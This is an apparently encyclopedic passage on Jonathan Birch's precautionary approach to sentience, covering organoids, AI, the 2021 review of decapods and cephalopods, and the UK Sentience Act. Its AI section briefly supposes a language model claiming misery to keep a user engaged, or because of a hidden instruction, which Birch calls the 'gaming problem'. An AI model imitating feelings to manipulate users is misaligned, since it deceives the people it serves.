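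Larvae don't qualify because their central complex is not fully developed. This exception is important in practice because many insect farms raise the larvae of black soldier flies or mealworm beetles and kill them before they become adults. Birch makes larvae an investigation priority and proposes that farms should need a licence, and should pay for welfare research where there isn't enough.

Birch admits that the argument from consistency can also support the opposite conclusion. Someone who finds it absurd to call every adult insect a sentience candidate could move sharks, lampreys and most insects down to investigation priorities together. Birch calls this a delicate judgement and expects that expert panels might reach different decisions. To make the decision matter less, he recommends some provisional protection for investigation priorities as well.

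R5 doesn't imply that every animal with a nervous system is sentient. The nematode worm *C. elegans* will cross a dangerously dry surface towards an attractive smell only if it is hungry enough. It seems to do this through a single connection by which hunger reduces its sensitivity to the danger. So although the behaviour resembles the goldfish's choice, Birch sees no need to suppose that the worm models its options at all, and he classes it only as an investigation priority.

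### Neural organoids

Neural organoids are pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells, often human ones. They could help scientists understand conditions such as autism and replace some animal experiments. Their small size is not a good reason to rule out sentience, since some already have about as many neurons as a bee.

Someone who locates feeling in the midbrain has more reason than most to worry about fishes and insects, but less reason to worry about the typical organoid, a cluster of cortical neurons without a brainstem. Cortical theories give more grounds for concern about organoids. Trujillo and colleagues grew cortical organoids for ten months and recorded increasingly strong and frequent bursts of synchronised activity. They trained a statistical model on brain recordings from premature babies alone, and it could estimate the ages of the older organoids better than chance. Birch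 found this alarming, though he stresses that it doesn't make an organoid equivalent to a baby's brain.

Even so, defenders of the cortical theories usually accept that a human cortex needs a working brainstem to keep it active, and a brain-dead patient is not a sentience candidate however much cortex is left. Birch concludes that it would be inconsistent to treat isolated cortical tissue as a candidate.

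Birch proposes a *brainstem rule* for neural organoids. An organoid is a sentience candidate if it develops a functioning brainstem, or connects itself to one, and the brainstem regulates arousal and produces cycles of sleep and waking. Merker, Panksepp and Solms would then have grounds to think that the organoid could feel. Their view is only a realistic possibility, so meeting the rule doesn't show that an organoid is sentient. The rule also leaves open whether an organoid without a brainstem could be a candidate, and other theories might supply grounds for thinking so.

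An organoid could acquire a brainstem by growing one or by being connected to an animal's. Some organoids have spontaneously grown the beginnings of eyes. When researchers placed organoids beside a mouse's spinal cord and muscle, the organoids grew connections to the cord and made the muscle contract. Birch imagines a later experiment with a mouse's whole living brainstem. He thinks people would have to treat the result as a sentience candidate, for the same reason they should treat a child with hydranencephaly as one.

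The rule also covers an artificial substitute that does the brainstem's main jobs of ranking bodily needs, coordinating responses to them and regulating arousal. Without this clause, researchers could use a machine to keep a piece of cortex in a wakeful state and claim that it had no brainstem. If an organoid becomes a candidate, Birch suggests either banning the creation of that type or requiring an ethical review like the one for animal experiments. He opposes a ban on all organoid research, partly because the alternative is often to experiment on mice, which almost everyone agrees can suffer.

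### Artificial intelligence

An artificial brainstem attached to living tissue is partly a machine, and an emulated brain would be entirely one. The OpenWorm project began in 2011 and aims to reproduce in software all 302 neurons of *C. elegans*. In 2014 the team connected an early version to a Lego robot. The robot backed away or moved forward when they triggered the right sensors, although nobody had programmed it to do so. A full emulation had still not appeared when Birch finished his book in December 2023. A map of the worm's connections doesn't show how strong they are or how they change with experience, and some of the worm's processing happens inside single neurons.

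If researchers emulated a fruit fly, Birch would count the emulation as a sentience candidate so long as it behaved in the ways that made the living fly one. The midbrain theories would therefore affect its treatment indirectly, since they are part of the reason for taking the fly seriously. But the case for the emulation's sentience also requires assuming that software can feel. Someone might accept a narrower version of Barron and Klein's third premise, on which the right kind of computation produces experience only in living neurons, and this would support sentience in the fly but not in the emulation.

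Large language models raise a different difficulty. People usually look for sentience in animals by collecting many signs of it and asking what best explains them. A language model learns to continue text by training on enormous quantities of human writing, including many descriptions of feelings and of what people find convincing, so it can produce the signs whether or not it feels anything. Birch calls this the *gaming problem*. It doesn't require an intention to deceive. For example, engineers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient for training doctors that grimaces when pressed, and a visitor who didn't know this might think someone was torturing it.

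The problem affects even quite dramatic behaviour. Birch imagines asking a language model for an advertisement for a soldering iron, and the model replying that it is miserable and wants to be treated as a person. He would find this weak evidence of sentience, but he would still suspect that the complaint came from a hidden instruction or served some goal, such as keeping the user talking. Crabs and fishes don't raise the same suspicion, because they have no information about what humans find persuasive, and nor would an emulated fly.

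Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner proposed testing whether an AI system easily grasps ideas such as ghosts, reincarnation and swapping bodies, which a conscious being should find natural. The system must not have read about these ideas, because it could then pass by repeating what people have written. Birch objects that nobody could remove all such material from a language model's training text without ruining the model.

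Birch therefore wants researchers to look for signs of sentience in a system's internal workings. His Proposal 24 takes these signs from computational theories of consciousness. Its two examples are Dehaene's global workspace theory, in which the brain broadcasts information widely, and Lau's perceptual reality monitoring theory, in which the brain marks some perceptions as reliable. If researchers found that a system had learned either mechanism in training, without anyone designing it in, Birch would call the system a sentience candidate.

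None of the three chapters on AI names a midbrain theory, and Birch does not explain why. One plausible reason is that computational theories describe processes a computer could carry out, so people can look for those processes in software. Another is that language models have no body to steer and no hunger to satisfy, so one would not expect them to contain much like a midbrain. A third is that the proposal offers its two theories only as examples.

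Even so, the omission fits badly with what Birch says about insects. His case for them relies on the possibility that sentience depends on the general kind of computation, however a brain carries it out. If that is a realistic possibility, a robot that modelled its body and surroundings, ranked its needs and chose its actions accordingly would seem to deserve the same consideration. Midbrain markers would also have an advantage, because the midbrain theories deal with needs and feelings from the start. A global workspace could broadcast information without anything feeling good or bad, and Birch has to add an evaluative component to Lau's theory before it can account for sentience.

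Very simple robots might meet such markers, but Birch has the same worry about the theories he does use. He and other researchers found no obvious technical barrier to building a minimal global workspace, and he admits that it is counterintuitive to treat such a simple system as a candidate. This could mean that the theories are still too crude, which would be a reason to improve the markers from both families of theory.

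Because a breakthrough might come suddenly, Birch proposes a *run-ahead principle*, under which rules for AI should take account of the risks from credible future systems and so be stricter than current systems alone would justify. The principle doesn't specify how strict they should be. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger wants a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial experience or knowingly risks doing so. Birch thinks a ban deserves discussion but leans towards licences and an enforceable code of practice, under which companies would have to publicly report any behaviour by their systems that counts as a marker of sentience in animals.

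Either policy needs a boundary, and nobody knows enough about sentience to draw a good one. A rule that covered only the clearest routes to artificial sentience would include simple brain emulations but not the language models that people argue about. Birch prefers to include the whole AI industry. He thinks this broad scope is more acceptable for a code of practice than for a ban. He would put both options to a citizens' panel.

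In December 2023 Birch judged that no language model was a sentience candidate, mainly because there were no solid tests, but he considered them investigation priorities. In his 2025 preprint, *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto*, he worries about two mistakes. Millions of users may come to believe that a chatbot is a conscious friend because it imitates one well, and a very alien kind of consciousness might arise in AI without anyone recognising it. He points out that different data centres may process successive steps of a single conversation, so the lasting companion the user seems to be talking to is an illusion. He does not think this rules out some other kind of experience, such as brief flickers each time the system produces a piece of text.

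## The 2021 review of decapods and cephalopods and the UK Sentience Act

Birch's ideas about precaution had influenced British law before he published the book. They began with a much simpler rule. In *Animal sentience and the precautionary principle*, Birch (2017) proposed that the law should protect a whole order of animals once a sound experiment has found one credible indicator of sentience in one of its species. Orders can be large, with about 300 species in the octopus order and about 15,000 in the decapods, which include crabs, lobsters, crayfish and shrimps.

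Birch wanted to maintain the standards for the experiment itself but wanted lawmakers to be generous when deciding how much to infer from a good result, because waiting for several indicators would delay protection for too long. One of his examples was the work of Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel, who gave hermit crabs electric shocks inside their shells and found that the crabs weighed the strength of the shock against the quality of the shell. Under Birch's rule, this result was enough to protect every decapod.

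Rachael Brown, of the Australian National University, objected that the rule leaves out animals with several weak signs of sentience. The review Birch later led for the government did consider many kinds of evidence together.

### The eight criteria

When the UK left the European Union, it stopped being bound by a treaty clause that recognised animals as sentient beings and required governments to pay full regard to their welfare. Campaigners wanted a replacement, and the government drafted a Bill that covered only vertebrates. To help decide whether to add some invertebrates, the environment department, Defra, commissioned a review of the evidence on decapods and cephalopods (octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and nautiluses). Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021) assessed more than 300 studies in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*.

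The team started from seven criteria that a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics had drawn up in 1991. They found some of these too narrow, such as one that asked for opioid receptors, and others too easy to meet. Their own list, often called the LSE criteria, has eight:

1. The animal has nociceptors, which are receptors that respond to harmful or potentially harmful stimuli.
2. It has brain regions that integrate information from different senses.
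3. Nerve pathways connect its nociceptors to those regions.
4. Its own neurotransmitters, or drugs such as painkillers and anti-anxiety medicines, change its response to harmful stimuli in a way that fits with the experience of pain or distress.
5. It makes motivational trade-offs, weighing a threat against a possible reward flexibly enough to suggest a common scale of value.
6. It protects itself flexibly, for example by tending a wound, in a way that suggests it represents where the injury is.
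7. It learns to associate harmful stimuli with neutral ones, or learns new ways to avoid harm.
8. When injured, it shows that it values a painkiller or anaesthetic, for example by learning to prefer a place where it can get one.

The team did not regard any of these as proof. After other researchers commented on the framework, the team tightened criterion 7 to exclude the simplest classical conditioning, in which two stimuli overlap in time. A rat's spinal cord can learn this way even when disconnected from the brain.

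The team rated how confident they were that each group of animals met each criterion. "Very high" meant that the evidence left no reasonable doubt, and "high" that the evidence convinced them although some doubt remained. They chose "medium" when they had concerns about the reliability of the evidence, "low" when there was little of it, and "very low" when it was seriously inadequate or missing. A low rating therefore does not mean that the group probably fails the criterion.

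| Criterion | Octopuses | True crabs | Penaeid shrimps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nociceptors | Very high | High | High |
| 2. Integrative brain regions | Very high | Very high | Low |
| 3. Connections between them | High | Low | Low |
| 4. Effects of drugs or neurotransmitters | High | Very high | Medium |
| 5. Motivational trade-offs | Medium | Low | Low |
| 6. Flexible self-protection | Very high | Very high | Low |
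| 7. Associative learning | Very high | High | Low |
| 8. Valuing pain relief | High | Very low | Very low |
| **Number rated high or very high** | **7** | **5** | **1** |

The team converted these counts into overall grades. Seven or eight criteria at high or very high confidence made the evidence of sentience "very strong", five or six made it "strong", and three or four made it "substantial". Octopuses had very strong evidence and true crabs strong evidence. Penaeid shrimps, which include the widely farmed whiteleg shrimp, received the lowest grade, in which sentience is classed as unknown if scientists have not done the research.

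This was a more demanding standard than Birch's 2017 rule. The team had only medium confidence that anomuran crabs, the group that includes hermit crabs, make motivational trade-offs, so that criterion did not count towards the crabs' total. Brown's worry also applies to the new scheme, because an animal with medium ratings throughout would score zero. However, the team warned that the grades were only a rule of thumb and that many uncertain indicators might justify extra caution.

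The same team has since updated these ratings. *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* (2026) rates octopuses and cuttlefish as meeting six criteria each, squid five and nautiluses one, which moves octopuses down from "very strong" to "strong". An earlier manuscript gave octopuses seven, and cuttlefish and squid four each. The totals clearly depend a good deal on judgement, although octopuses score at least six in every version.

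### Octopuses and crayfish

Robyn Crook's 2021 experiment on pygmy octopuses was an important part of the case for octopus sentience. She let the animals choose between three chambers with different patterns on the walls, and divided them into four groups of seven or eight. She injected one group with harmless saline, another with acetic acid, a third with acetic acid and later lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, and the fourth with saline and then lidocaine. Crook paired the injections with particular chambers and then tested which chamber each animal preferred.

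Octopuses injected with acid avoided the chamber where they had received it, even if they had liked that chamber before. They also scraped at the skin where the acid had gone in. If they then received lidocaine, they stopped scraping and came to prefer the chamber where they had been given the drug. Octopuses injected with saline did not develop this preference after lidocaine, so the drug does not seem to be attractive in itself. After the acid injection, recordings from the nerves between the arms and the brain showed a long period of intense activity, which lidocaine silenced.

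*Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* reports that Schnell and colleagues criticized Crook's design for lacking a group that received acid and then saline in place of lidocaine. Octopuses in that group might also have come to prefer the second chamber, perhaps just because it wasn't where they had been hurt. The missing group weakens the evidence that octopuses value pain relief, but it does not affect the finding that they learned to avoid the place associated with acid.

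In 2014 Fossat and colleagues, at the University of Bordeaux, tested crayfish in a maze with light and dark arms. Crayfish that had been stressed with an electric field became much less willing to enter the light arms. Stressed crayfish injected with the human anti-anxiety drug chlordiazepoxide (Librium) explored the light arms again, while a control group given saline did not recover in the same way. The neurotransmitter serotonin seemed to be involved, and a follow-up study found that crayfish with more serotonin in their brains avoided the light more strongly. In another study, crayfish exposed to aggression from other crayfish showed similar avoidance.

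Fossat and colleagues called the state "anxiety-like". The drug's effect makes it hard to explain the avoidance as a fixed reflex, but a brain state could control exploration without feeling like anything. The review counted the result towards criterion 4.

### Is five out of eight enough?

Fischer, Gottlieb and Schnell (2025), in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, defend setting the threshold for legal protection at five of the eight criteria. Schnell also co-wrote the 2021 review. They point out that in 1970 the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act to birds, except for those used in research and farming. They estimate that the evidence available in 1969 would have met only three criteria. They argue that if extending the Act was right, meeting five should be enough today.

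One could object that people already had good reason to think birds were sentient, whatever the experiments had found. Fischer and colleagues reply that this was much less obvious in 1969, when behaviourism was influential and many people thought consciousness required language or a neocortex. But their argument benefits from hindsight. We may approve of the 1970 decision because of what scientists have since learned about birds, and that would not show that three criteria were a good enough reason at the time.

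Mason and Lavery raise a different objection, that some things most people consider unconscious meet several of the criteria. An unconscious person meets the first four, which the 2021 scheme would call substantial evidence. This example is a weak objection because the criteria are about what a kind of animal can feel, not what an individual is feeling now. Decerebrate animals, whose higher brain regions surgeons have removed or disconnected, are a stronger one. Decerebrate rats protect themselves flexibly, and decerebrate cats can learn simple associations. A supporter of Merker might want to know how much of the midbrain was still working before agreeing that these animals feel nothing.

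Fischer and colleagues suggest giving more weight to criteria that are stronger evidence of sentience. For example, valuing pain relief might be worth two points and associative learning one. They would also treat good evidence that an animal lacks a trait as evidence against sentience, and use evolutionary relationships to fill gaps in the research. They also worry about double counting. Crook's experiment alone bears on criteria 4, 5 and 8, so an octopus's total overstates the number of independent findings. Fischer and colleagues think such changes could affect which precautions people should take for insects, but probably not whether they should take any.

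### How much the review relied on midbrain theories

The 2021 report does not mention Merker or Panksepp where it sets out its framework. It describes the neocortex as the brain region most closely linked to experience in humans. Because invertebrate brains are so different, the team relied heavily on behaviour that seems to require an animal to integrate information centrally.

In the book, Birch says the criteria fit especially well with theories that connect sentience to the central integration of information for learning and decision-making. These include Merker's and Panksepp's theories, global workspace theory, and Feinberg and Mallatt's theory, which emphasises maps that combine several senses. The criteria also fit Ginsburg and Jablonka's theory, according to which an open-ended capacity for associative learning is a sign of consciousness.

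The team looked for signs of sentience that would be relevant under several credible theories, without choosing between the theories. Birch calls this approach "theory-light". A sign can raise the overall probability of sentience even if it is evidence under only one theory, as long as that theory has some chance of being true and the sign does not count against sentience under any other.

Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives a 20 per cent chance to a theory on which trade-offs matter. If that theory is true, she thinks, evidence of trade-offs raises the probability that a crab is sentient from 0.3 to 0.8. If it is false, the probability stays at 0.1 either way. Before seeing the evidence, her overall probability is

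0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.14.

Afterwards, assuming that the evidence does not change her opinion of the theory itself, it is

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24.

She has not had to accept the theory, but the size of the increase depends on how seriously she takes it.

Merker's influence is clearest in how Birch interprets Crook's experiment in the book. If the octopuses had only associated the pattern on the wall with acid, one would expect the pattern to make them scrape their skin. Instead, they changed which place they preferred. Birch thinks this requires a system that evaluates places in light of past experience, which is the kind of system that Merker considers sufficient for sentience.

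The midbrain theories matter much less to the review than to the book's case for sharks and lampreys. Someone who rejected them could still accept the review's criteria on the basis of global workspace theory. They apply to crabs and octopuses only under R5, the most inclusive of Birch's five positions. In decapods, Birch emphasises the hemiellipsoid bodies, which are involved in learning and memory, rather than the central complex, which Barron and Klein originally compared to the midbrain.

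### The focus on pain

The 2021 report defines sentience as the capacity to have feelings, including pleasant ones, but its criteria mostly concern pain. The team focused on pain for practical reasons, since British law gives special importance to pain and suffering and most of the experiments had tested for signs of pain.

Birch has since said he regrets how closely the team followed the 1991 criteria. Octopuses did well on the pain criteria, but without the pain experiments they could have scored low despite other evidence of sentience, such as their play. He says the team might have chosen a less pain-centred approach if it had been free to do so. He would also probably have looked at more kinds of invertebrate, but Defra had fixed the scope.

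*Dimensional welfare beyond pain*, a commentary on the book, recommends keeping the LSE criteria to establish that an animal's welfare is at stake, then profiling its experience across five domains to work out what captivity deprives it of. It calls for legally binding standards of care based on these profiles. This would address the problem for animals that already meet the criteria, but not for an animal that feels frustration or pleasure without showing the usual signs of pain.

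In *On the edge of science*, Briffa and Sneddon (2026) raise the broader difficulty of defining sentience in a way that scientists can test. The 2021 review illustrates this difficulty, since its definition of sentience includes joy and boredom but none of its criteria directly tests for either. Briffa and Sneddon still think Birch's book makes a compelling case for continuing the research.

### Why the law covers every decapod

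The review's results were uneven and did not settle which animals the law should cover. The evidence was especially thin for penaeid shrimps. Strausfeld and colleagues had stained the brains of crustaceans from thirteen lineages and found that the hemiellipsoid bodies of whiteleg shrimps were unusually small and poorly defined. These regions may have lost much of their function, or the shrimps may rely less on smell, which provides much of the regions' input in other decapods.

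Birch and colleagues considered protecting only the Pleocyemata, the suborder that contains crabs, lobsters, crayfish and some shrimps, but not penaeid shrimps. They recommended including all decapods and all cephalopods instead. One reason was consistency, since the law protects every mammal even though scientists have studied sentience in only a few species. Another was that officials across government would have to understand the law, and few of them know the term "Pleocyemata".

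The practical argument is reasonable, but the decision went further than the team's grading scheme. Under that scheme, evidence from better-studied relatives might justify including less-studied animals that met three or four criteria in the law, but penaeid shrimps met only one. In the 2024 book's terms, penaeids are only investigation priorities, while the Pleocyemata are sentience candidates. The 2021 report did not use these categories. It recommended that the law *regard* all decapods and cephalopods as sentient, which is stronger than calling them "candidates" but need not mean that science has settled the question.

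*Animal welfare risks from commercial practices involving cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans*, published by members of the team in 2025, describes the evidence as incomplete and still open to disagreement. Defra proposed an amendment to the Bill when it published the review in November 2021, and a campaign briefing from Better Deal for Animals, *Report stage of Animal Welfare Sentience Bill* (2021), welcomed the change. Parliament acted on the evidence despite its limits, and the Bill became law on 28 April 2022.

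### What the Sentience Act requires

The UK's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* defines "animal" as any vertebrate other than a human, any cephalopod and any decapod. Ministers can add other invertebrates if both Houses of Parliament agree. The Act requires the Secretary of State to set up an Animal Sentience Committee and appoint its members.

The Committee may report on whether the government is giving "all due regard" to the ways a policy might harm the welfare of animals as sentient beings. It can also recommend changes that respect laws and customs relating to religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage. The Secretary of State must respond to Parliament within three months, not counting certain periods when Parliament is not sitting. The Committee cannot block a policy or force ministers to follow its advice, and it cannot report on matters that the devolved legislatures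 in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland are responsible for.

Birch describes the Act as putting policymakers under a duty to pay all due regard to animal welfare, but the Act's text is weaker. It lets the Committee ask whether ministers have paid due regard and requires them to answer, without stating a separate duty to pay it. The UK government's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) call this an "accountability mechanism".

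The Act also sets no rules for farmers, fishers or cooks. The review had recommended adding decapods and cephalopods to the Animal Welfare Act 2006, but the Sentience Act did not do this. It also did not adopt the review's proposals to ban declawing crabs and selling live decapods to untrained people.

### Boiling alive

The review recommended banning the boiling of live decapods whenever a more humane method is available, unless the animals are first effectively stunned with electricity. It described spiking crabs in two places and splitting lobsters along the whole body as among the most reasonable methods. The Sentience Act does not mention boiling, but regulations from 2015 already prohibit causing an animal avoidable pain, distress or suffering when killing it.

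In Defra's *Animal welfare strategy for England* (2025), published on 22 December 2025, the government promised guidance on which ways of killing decapods comply with the existing rules, and said the guidance would make clear that live boiling is "not an acceptable killing method". Semafor's *England will ban boiling lobsters alive* (2025) reported this as a forthcoming ban, but The Staff Canteen's *UK government maintains plan to end boiling of live crustaceans* explained that it was existing policy, not a change in legislation. In the strategy, the government also promised more research on how live decapods and cephalopods move through the supply chain, according to Fish Farmer's *England announces intention to improve farmed fish welfare*.

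In January 2026, SAGB's *crustacean welfare statement* (2026) noted that the shellfish industry was still waiting for the guidance. In July, UK Human Rights Blog's *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (2026) discussed a letter whose authors argue that boiling decapods alive is already unlawful. They point out that a competent person can kill a decapod by splitting it in no more than ten seconds, whereas boiling can take several minutes, so the additional suffering is avoidable. Their argument depends on the 2015 regulations as well as the Sentience Act, because recognising that a lobster is sentient does not by itself make any method of killing it illegal.
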